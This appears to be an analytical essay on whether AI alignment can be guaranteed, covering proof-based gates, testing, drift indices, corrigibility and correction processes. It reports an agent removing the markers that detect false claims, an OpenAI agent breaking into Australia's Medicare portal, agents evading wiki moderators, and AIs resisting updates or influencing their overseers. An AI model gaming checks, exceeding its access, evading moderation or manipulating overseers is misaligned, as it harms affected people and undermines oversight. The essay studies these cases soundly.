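One way around the obstacle is for each generation to use a weaker proof system than the one before. A strong system can prove that a weaker one is trustworthy, so the agent can approve a successor that uses the weaker one. But a chain that starts 50 levels up can run for only 50 generations, and each generation can prove less than its predecessor, even though successors are meant to be improvements.

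Another approach replaces certainty with probability. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a system can consistently assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, as long as it allows arbitrarily small errors. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives an algorithm that learns to trust its own future beliefs about mathematics. These results hold in the limit of infinite time or precision, so they don't show how far a system should trust its successor at a particular time.

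The Löbian obstacle arises only when the agent approves all of its successor's decisions in advance. If the successor has to submit a proof for each payment, a checker can verify each proof as it arrives. People can also believe that *T* is sound even though *T* can't prove it, as mathematicians routinely do. The obstacle is therefore a serious problem for an AI that has to approve its own successors indefinitely, but much less of one for a company that keeps a fixed checker outside the agent.

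### Predicting whether the next version will be safe

The second half of Gumbau Mezquita's argument represents self-modification as a rule Φ that turns each program *x* into a successor Φ(*x*). The rule preserves the safety status of *x* if *x* and Φ(*x*) are both safe or both unsafe. The argument assumes that the successor's behaviour depends only on the original program's behaviour. It counts a program that never produces any output as unsafe and requires the rule to leave that program unsafe. The rule must also turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

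Under these conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the rule preserves the program's status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

The theorem is correct, but Gumbau Mezquita draws a stronger conclusion from it that doesn't follow. The conclusion is that even when a system is known to be safe now, no algorithm can decide whether it will be safe after the next change, so only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate. This fails in the paper's own example, where a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and the rule turns each program into one that answers input 0 at most. No successor is safe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right about the successor of every safe program. The undecidable question is whether the original program is safe, which the conclusion assumes is already known.

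Moser and colleagues prove a more limited claim, that if a proposed successor can be any program, no automatic gate can accept every improvement and nothing else. Their proof uses the same construction as Melo and colleagues', here a successor that runs the gate on its own code and then does the opposite of what the gate's verdict implies. Keeping the gate's code secret makes such a successor harder to write, but it still exists.

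The company can accept a gate that rejects some improvements. Suppose it replaces its agent only when the new version comes with a valid proof that it meets the specification. This update rule never turns a safe agent into an unsafe one, so Gumbau Mezquita's theorem doesn't apply to it. If the first version meets the specification, every later version will too, however long the company keeps updating the agent.

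Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the check in this design can be fast. The company can leave the old version running during the check, so the objection that the system has to stop and wait is weak. A stronger objection is that the system must give up safe changes whose proofs are too long. With today's verifiers, that could be nearly all changes to a large network, so a company that insisted on this rule might never update its agent unless the specification concerned only something simple outside the network, such as the gate.

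### Who checks the checker

Gumbau Mezquita argues that if a simple program can't judge an advanced AI, using another advanced AI as the judge doesn't solve the problem. A supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI that modifies itself, so it needs a supervisor too. However many supervisors are added, nobody has certified the one at the top.

This argument is weak because supervisors don't have to work out for themselves what the AI will do. A checker can check a proof that it could never have found. Finding two factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The regress theorem also assumes that every supervisor modifies itself, but the 300-line proof checker that Tegmark and Omohundro mention doesn't. The chain of supervisors can therefore end at a program that people can read in an afternoon, though they still have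 to trust the specification, the axioms and the hardware.

The regress is a real concern when there is no proof to check. Leike's plan to have each generation of AI researchers align the next relies on systems that judge their successors by experiment and argument, and a 300-line program can't confirm that those judgements are right.

### Testing in place of proof

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, is the best-known descendant of Schmidhuber's idea. It describes a coding agent that edits its own code and tests the changes instead of proving them beneficial, because for most changes such a proof is impossible in practice. Each new version attempts a set of programming problems. Versions that still work go into an archive, and later versions descend from them. The underlying language model stays the same. The agent's success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0%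 on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

A proof requirement would probably have prevented these large gains. But when the researchers tried to use the method to stop the agent from falsely claiming to have run its tools, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers the scoring program used to detect false claims.

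Tests can also mislead without any cheating. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that all pass a test with a time limit while the system gets steadily worse. With ten tasks, their construction looks like this:

| Version | Right and in time | Right but too slow | Wrong | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
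| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

After each update, the system solves one more task fast enough to count but gets another one wrong. The test can't detect the loss because the system's earlier answers to that task were too slow to count. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally running the test with a longer limit, which would reveal the problem here. The example also shows that a proof of improvement at every step is not enough if the improvement is in a proxy.

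A different approach is to measure how far a system has moved from where it began. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a Goal Drift Index, which compares a system's current answers with its original ones:

index = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary.

The terms measure changes in the answers' meaning, overall statistical pattern, format and word choice. Improvement stops if the index exceeds 0.44.

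They tried this on 189 tasks with up to 20 rounds of improvement each. The average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.35 in all three subject areas:

| Tasks | Quality at start | Quality at end | Broken constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 170 |

Of the 170 broken constraints, 91 were fabrications and 48 were cases of overconfidence. So the worst results came where the right answer was hardest to check mechanically, which is discouraging for properties that are also hard to check, such as serving a company well.

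The index has a serious weakness, which is that a change in meaning alone can't stop improvement. The meaning term can't exceed 1 and has a weight of 0.38, so if the other three terms stayed at zero, the index could reach only 0.38. An agent that began to approve forged invoices in its usual format and vocabulary might barely raise it. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index also can't reveal a problem that was there at the start, because it measures only distance from the starting point.

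The experiment also differs from self-modification. In each round, the same 8-billion-parameter model received a new prompt with feedback on its previous answer, so the results concern repeated revision more than successor systems. The paper gives both 27.5% and 91.5% as the share of tasks that settled before the limit. The second figure matches its count of 173 out of 189.

### Systems that stop changing

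A company could avoid all of these problems by training its agent once and never changing it, but Spizzirri argues in *The Specification Trap* (2026) that the frozen system would then face a moving target, much like the one Großmann describes. The trap begins when a specification is no longer revised in response to what it governs.

Spizzirri gives an example about consent, in which developers train an assistant to get users' approval before it does anything important. Over time, users grow attached to the assistant and approve things they would once have refused. The assistant still gets explicit approval every time, as the specification requires, but that approval is no longer good evidence of what users would choose without the assistant's influence. The specification doesn't mention this difference because no one foresaw it when writing the specification.

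The paper also states a theorem but leaves the proof to a companion paper. According to the theorem, if developers freeze a system after training and monitor it only through a proxy, nobody can guarantee that it will stay aligned with the true target across the conditions it may meet in use. This is plausible because the proxy may diverge from the target under conditions that training didn't include. The theorem doesn't establish how likely those conditions are, and it wouldn't apply to a system whose monitor checks the target directly.

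Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor from outside. The payments agent fits that description fairly well as long as its managers keep reading the requests they approve.

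## Whether treating alignment as an ongoing process removes the need for a guarantee

Spizzirri's frozen assistant goes wrong because nobody revises it, so the natural remedy is to keep revising it. People watch what the system does, correct its mistakes, and change the standard when their values change. Several writers go further and hold that alignment is this ongoing activity. For them, certifying a system as aligned makes little sense, because a certificate that was accurate when issued might not be reliable ten years later.

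If they are right, the company could stop trying to define "serves the company well" mathematically and rely on its managers to notice when the payments agent goes wrong and fix it. The company's safety would then depend on how well the managers do this.

### Why people call alignment a process

There are at least four reasons for this view, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

People's values change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food, so the assistant has to act against either her earlier wishes or her current ones.

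AI systems can also change the values by which people judge them. Suppose Alice's assistant learned in training to maximise her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health may satisfy her more than encouraging her to eat vegetables. If the assistant soothes her instead, she ends up eating badly but is sincerely happy with the assistant.

Systems and their surroundings change as well. De Font-Reaulx's *Alignment as a Dynamic Process* (2022) considers AIs whose own aims develop over their lifetime, and argues that artificial general intelligence has a substantial probability of being like this. Choosing the right aims before switching on such a system would not be enough. The designer would also need a "meta-function" that guides the developing aims to an equilibrium in which the system behaves as human values require.

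Großmann is more concerned with how systems interact, and argues that a group of aligned agents need not be an aligned group. Shen and colleagues (2026), whose work Großmann cites, built organisations out of models trained to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The organisations were more effective than single agents at meeting business goals, but did worse on the constitution's ethical principles. Großmann concedes that no study of this kind has shown that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

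Finally, nobody has the authority to decide what AI should be aligned with. *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* objects to each candidate. Individual users gave good ratings to an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI then withdrew. Shareholders want profit, majorities can oppress minorities, and AI developers are a small and unrepresentative group. People could ask an AI to work out the true morality, but they would have to know that it was aligned before they could trust its answer. The essay compares alignment to parenting, marriage, diplomacy and running an economy, none of which is ever finished.

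In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) review 172 papers and combine several of these reasons in one definition. They conclude that value alignment is an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents. The process puts abstract values into practice in different contexts, manages the cognitive limits of both sides, and balances the conflicting demands of different groups. Großmann thinks this is closer to the right view than any definition of alignment as a fixed property. The definition summarizes what researchers write about well, but it can't show that the process works.

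Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, offers the most detailed proposal for how alignment might work as an ongoing process. Chai compares current training methods to a city without property rights or traffic laws, where police have to settle every dispute. Chai proposes instead an AI made of five modules that compete for computing resources under rules that penalise misbehaviour. For example, if the system makes up an answer that contradicts its stored facts, the modules responsible lose resources in later rounds. Chai argues for this design without testing it experimentally, and admits that the modules might all settle on bland answers because those use the fewest resources. People therefore have to monitor the system permanently.

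### From "ongoing" to "no formal criterion"

Alignment could be an ongoing process and still need a formal criterion. Keeping a house at 20 degrees is also an ongoing process, because the weather changes and people leave windows open. An engineer can still state the required temperature exactly and, given assumptions about the weather and the boiler, prove that the heating will hold it.

The four reasons rule out a formula for human values that nobody ever revises. But rules with dates attached, an agreed procedure and repeated checks can deal with most kinds of change, and all of them still use an explicit standard. The exception is influence on people's values, because it may change the standard in the wrong direction without anyone objecting.

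Without a standard, it is also hard to tell whether a change is a correction. Suppose the managers retrain the agent every month based on whatever bothered them most that month. By December, they won't know whether the agent is better than it was in January.

Großmann's own position is more moderate than the slogan. The paper objects to relying only on one-time certification, which leaves room for repeated certification.

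### What a correcting process needs

A process that keeps a system aligned has to meet four conditions:

1. Something signals that an error has occurred.
2. Correction removes error faster than error grows.
3. People can undo the errors.
4. The system doesn't corrupt the signal or block the correction.

A small calculation shows how these conditions interact. It is an illustration and doesn't describe any real system. Let *e*(*t*) be the average loss per payment, in dollars, from the agent's mistakes after *t* months. The agent learns partly from its own past payments, so old mistakes lead to new ones and the loss grows by a fraction *g* each month. The managers then remove a fraction *c* of it, and changes in the business add a new loss *d*:

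*e*(*t* + 1) = (1 + *g*)(1 − *c*)*e*(*t*) + *d*.

With *g* = 0.2, *c* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.01, each month's loss is 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 times the previous month's, plus one cent. The loss settles where *e* = 0.84*e* + 0.01, at about 6 cents per payment, which the company can tolerate.

If the managers remove only 10% a month, the multiplier is 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. Starting from zero, the loss reaches $1.13 per payment after 30 months and about $275 after 100, and it keeps growing without limit. The managers hold their monthly review in both cases, and a visitor to the office might not notice any difference between them. What matters is whether

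*c* > *g*/(1 + *g*),

which here means removing more than a sixth of the error each month.

A weak signal makes this harder. If the managers know about only half the mistakes and fix 30% of those, they remove 15% in total. The multiplier is then 1.02, so a process that would have worked with good information slowly fails. Delay also makes it harder. If the managers correct the agent only every fifth month, the loss grows about 2.5-fold between corrections, and they have to remove 60% of it each time to keep up.

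The equation also applies only if any loss, however large, can shrink the next month, which isn't true of an emptied bank account. And because the loss settles at 6 cents instead of zero, the agent never stops making mistakes. If each month brings even a tiny chance of an irreversible mistake, the risk accumulates, as it does over successive generations of a system.

### Moving the guarantee to the process

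To rely on this process, the company needs some assurance that *c* is above *g*/(1 + *g*) and will stay there as the agent gets more capable. It also needs to know that the agent can't edit the records that the managers read. These claims about the process need the same kind of justification as the earlier claims about the agent, so treating alignment as an ongoing process doesn't remove the need for a guarantee.

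Chai comes close to accepting this. It says a correctable system needs *transparency*, so that people can see its present state; *sensitivity*, so that a drift towards misalignment produces visible signs; and *responsiveness*, so that it changes as intended when people adjust it. Chai says these properties guarantee that people can recognise, diagnose and address bad outcomes, though not that outcomes will be good. That guarantee would be extremely valuable, but somebody would still have to establish it. It also leaves out speed, so people may diagnose a problem correctly but too late to prevent serious harm.

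Some guarantees about a process are easier to get than guarantees about a network. People write the code for audit logs, access controls and off-switches, so they can often prove things about them, much as they can for the payment gate. But how quickly errors grow depends on what the agent learns, and the company can only estimate the growth rate from experience. If a new model's errors grow twice as fast, last year's estimate may be dangerously low.

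### When the person giving the signal changes

Carroll and colleagues study the hardest case, in which the system influences the people who correct it. The usual mathematical model of a learning agent has a fixed reward function, but in theirs the reward *R*_θ depends on the person's state of mind θ (their preferences, beliefs and emotions), which the AI's actions can change.

Their example is Bob, whose AI can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob at first hates conspiracy theories, so he rates the first exposure at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates every later exposure at +100. If the AI exposes him *T* times, his ratings add up to

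−100 + 100(*T* − 1) = 100(*T* − 2),

which is positive whenever *T* is more than 2. An AI that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him, although he objected at the start.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which of a person's states of mind should count, and find faults in all of them. Four show the pattern:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
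|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | The AI converts him, because his later approval outweighs his first objection |
| Bob's at the end | The AI converts him, because his first objection doesn't count at all |
| Bob's at the start | If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him one, even if he later changes his mind |
| Every Bob he could become | The AI may be unable to do anything |

The rule in the last row allows a policy π only if every possible version of Bob likes it at least as much as inaction:

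*EU*_θ(π) ≥ *EU*_θ(inaction) for every θ.

This protects Bob from unwanted influence, but his two possible selves disagree so completely that only inaction passes.

Making the AI plan over a shorter period doesn't reliably help either. An AI that looks only one step ahead has no reason to start a slow campaign of persuasion, but it will still serve clickbait, because clickbait gets attention immediately, even though it erodes trust later.

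This weakens the case for correction by retraining. Suppose developers collect fresh ratings from Bob every month. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy content, and Carroll and colleagues point out that periodic retraining may then keep him a conspiracy theorist, with no error detected. The company's monthly review fails in the same way if the agent wears its managers down until they approve everything, because the review relies on their approval.

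Carroll and colleagues also note that a different story with the same mathematics could make the influence seem desirable. For instance, Bob might hate running until his AI gets him to try it. A formula can't determine whether the AI should follow Bob's earlier or later preferences, so somebody has to make a moral judgement. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, since people often manage, without any theory, to help friends whose preferences change.

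One partial remedy is to keep a source of judgement that the system can't influence. The company could ask auditors who never deal with the agent to rate a sample of its payments, and compare their ratings with the managers'. If the ratings increasingly differ, something has changed the managers' judgement. This works less well for a chatbot that half the population talks to every day, because there may be few people left to act as auditors.

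### Systems that help people correct them

Treating alignment as an ongoing process is much more likely to work if the system itself helps with correction, as Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) argues. Christiano calls an agent *corrigible* if it helps people find and fix its mistakes, stay informed about what it does, and remain in effective control of it.

Christiano argues that corrigibility tends to strengthen itself. An ordinary agent prefers successors that share its own preferences, so it passes on any slight mistakes in them. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it has only a rough idea of those preferences, it can know that the overseer wants that idea to improve. Christiano concludes that many slightly different starting points, which form what he calls a broad basin of attraction, lead to the same good result, and that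 small errors in successive systems do no harm.

In terms of the payments example, a corrigible agent reports its own mistakes, so *c* may rise as the agent becomes more capable. Christiano also thinks people could treat corrigibility as an invariant if their formalisation of it were good enough, even if inexact, because small errors would correct themselves. That would avoid much of the difficulty of specifying it exactly.

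It is uncertain whether corrigibility is stable enough to survive errors. Christiano says that some small changes would still make an agent lose it, and that learned corrigibility doesn't by itself protect against failures of robustness. An agent could cooperate on every input it has seen and stop cooperating on a strange one. Errors in the channel for corrections are particularly dangerous. If an update accidentally makes the payments agent ignore messages from its managers, no later message can repair it, however cooperative it was before.

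It also matters which version of its overseer the agent defers to. Suppose a manager asks a long series of questions, gets honest answers, and comes away convinced of something false. An agent that defers to her current views has no reason to restore her earlier belief, but one that defers to her views from last year will resist her when she changes her mind for good reasons. The basin of attraction doesn't solve this problem, which is the same as Bob's.

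*The limits of corrigibility* argues that, outside a few simple examples, strong corrigibility requires the AI to work out human values, and that this matters more as its decisions become more powerful and longer-term. For example, an agent that keeps its managers informed must choose which of a thousand facts to mention first, and almost any choice will influence what they decide. To inform them without manipulating them, it needs some idea of what good reasoning looks like. Christiano would reply that an AI can easily predict that people object to deception. That seems right for plain lies, but it is less clear that an AI could as easily predict which ways of ordering a briefing people would object to.

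*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tries to build corrigibility into an agent's goal. Its abstract explains that many half-learned goals give an AI a reason to avoid further training. For example, an agent that has so far learned only to make payments quickly would do worse at that goal if its managers trained it to be more careful. The method has the agent predict what reward it would get if it could prevent updates at no cost, then uses those predictions to construct a goal under which preventing updates brings no advantage. The construction can extend to any successors the agent builds.

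Experiments in two gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares, produced the desired behaviour. A gridworld is much simpler than a company's accounts department, but the approach is interesting because it uses a formal definition to get a system that accepts correction, which is what treating alignment as an ongoing process most requires.

### Testing the training process

Adam Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI, suggests a different way to justify trust in a process, which is to test the whole procedure that produces a model (*Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, 2025). Developers would create many simulated environments, each with its own training data and simulated inhabitants. In each one, they would run the procedure from the beginning, release the resulting model into the simulation, and use a program to decide whether the outcome was a failure. Failures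 could range from unfairness to the death of everyone in the simulation. This way, developers could observe long-term consequences that would be far too dangerous to test in reality.

If the environments are independent draws from some distribution, a procedure that succeeds in all of them will probably succeed in the next one. By the rule of three, if the procedure has no failures in 300 environments, developers can say with 95% confidence that it fails in at most 1% of such environments. To run it 50 times with at most a 1% total risk of failure, they would need a limit of 0.02% per run, which requires 15,000 environments without a failure.

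This is the kind of guarantee about a process that the process view needs. It may also reduce the problem of models that recognise tests, because a model trained only on data from a simulated world has no real world to compare it with. Kalai's broad range of environments is a sensible precaution, because a single detailed simulation of the real world is useless if it is wrong in some important way, while a varied collection may still reveal the problem.

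Kalai acknowledges several difficulties. The guarantee covers the real world only if the real world is a plausible sample from the simulated distribution, and nobody knows how to show that it is. Simulators may be too simple or too strict. Each environment also requires a full training run, so 300 of them would cost roughly 300 times as much as one, and 15,000 would be infeasible for a frontier model. Developers could use smaller models, but then they would have to assume that what works for small models also works for large ones.

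The procedure is also harder to simulate if it includes people. In a real correcting process, managers read reports, get tired and argue with each other, so the simulated inhabitants have to do the same realistically.

### Would a reliable process count as a solution?

A commenter on the category-mistake essay argues that someone who built an automated system generally competent at managing, maintaining and negotiating could claim to have solved those problems. Likewise, a method that reliably keeps AI systems aligned while values, systems and surroundings change solves alignment in the sense most people care about, even though the work never stops.

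Leike's path B was already an ongoing process, since it included a way of eliciting values that adapts over time, so the dispute is partly about words. The essay is right that no single paper will let everyone stop thinking about alignment, but someone might still publish a method that keeps working each year.

The remaining disagreement is about how reliable the process has to be. The essay says that about 40% of marriages end in divorce and that no country has made its economy immune to recessions. Marriage and economic management are fair examples of ongoing processes, but people tolerate their failures because they usually recover from them. If some failures of advanced AI are permanent, the alignment process has to be far more reliable than marriage.

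*Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI* adds a reason why even a good process may not last. In its story, an AI has devised an excellent two-day check that its successor will share its goals. It then discovers that less careful rivals are catching up fast and will gain a permanent advantage unless it releases the successor within two hours, so it decides to run a shorter check. Competition of this kind lets errors grow faster and leaves less time to correct them. A commenter replies that networks with fewer connections will be easier to verify, so careful checking may not always be so slow. The author accepts this is possible but expects that checking could use up a significant share of resources for a very long time.

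The process view therefore doesn't justify being relaxed about AI development. Großmann worries that waiting for a complete solution will delay measures people need now, such as stronger institutions and clear responsibility for what agents do. Those measures are worth taking in any case. But if nobody can prove that a system is aligned or show that the process for correcting it works, the case for going ahead with development is weaker.

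### How correction worked in 2026

An incident in Australia tested all of this in practice. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent had the task of researching public spending on medicines as part of an internal evaluation. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal of another, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline, from documents that the government released to parliament:

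| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has the incident on record | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* counts 84 days from the breach to the email, using the US date of the breach, 18 June. OpenAI sent the email to a public address for reporting vulnerabilities, and the prime minister's office heard nine days later.

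Detection was the weakest part of the process. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor the government detected the breach when it happened. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed billions of evaluation and training runs. OpenAI deserves some credit for this, because the evidence was in the records and it looked for it. But for more than seven weeks, nothing in the process was correcting this error.

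ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI spent the next four weeks on what it called "validating and investigating the facts". Careful checking is reasonable before accusing one's own agent of hacking a government. But during that time anyone else could still find the vulnerability, and the people who could fix it didn't know about it.

The damage seems to have been limited. The agent saw aggregate statistics and the names of internal files, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The process had more than 80 days to work because the error happened to be fairly harmless. If the agent had deleted the records, much less of the damage could have been corrected.

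Another episode that summer may show agents interfering with correction. AI agents had been posting pages on DseWiki, a German wiki. When the moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find, according to researchers cited by Fortune (2026). The activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the site. The researchers took this as evidence that OpenAI employees had noticed and shut the agents down. If so, correction worked, but nobody outside OpenAI could learn from it, because the company didn't disclose the episode at the time.

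OpenAI later said that it and others needed to be more open about such incidents and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting them, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. This is a serious gap if society as a whole is to do the correcting, because governments and other companies can respond only to errors they hear about. Fortune notes that even the outside review of the Hugging Face attack covered only about one week, on terms that OpenAI set. In Australia, the government responded to the Medicare breach with a taskforce and a rapid review, and the case strengthened its plans for AI safety legislation in 2027. Institutions do adapt, as Großmann hopes, but they take months or years.

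Pausing a system gives people time to catch up. In the equation's terms, when OpenAI paused its long-task model, it stopped errors from growing while new tests and monitoring improved its ability to remove them. That was a good use of a pause, but OpenAI was repairing failures that somebody had already seen. The Medicare breach ended more than seven weeks before OpenAI recorded it, so a pause at that point could only have prevented another breach.
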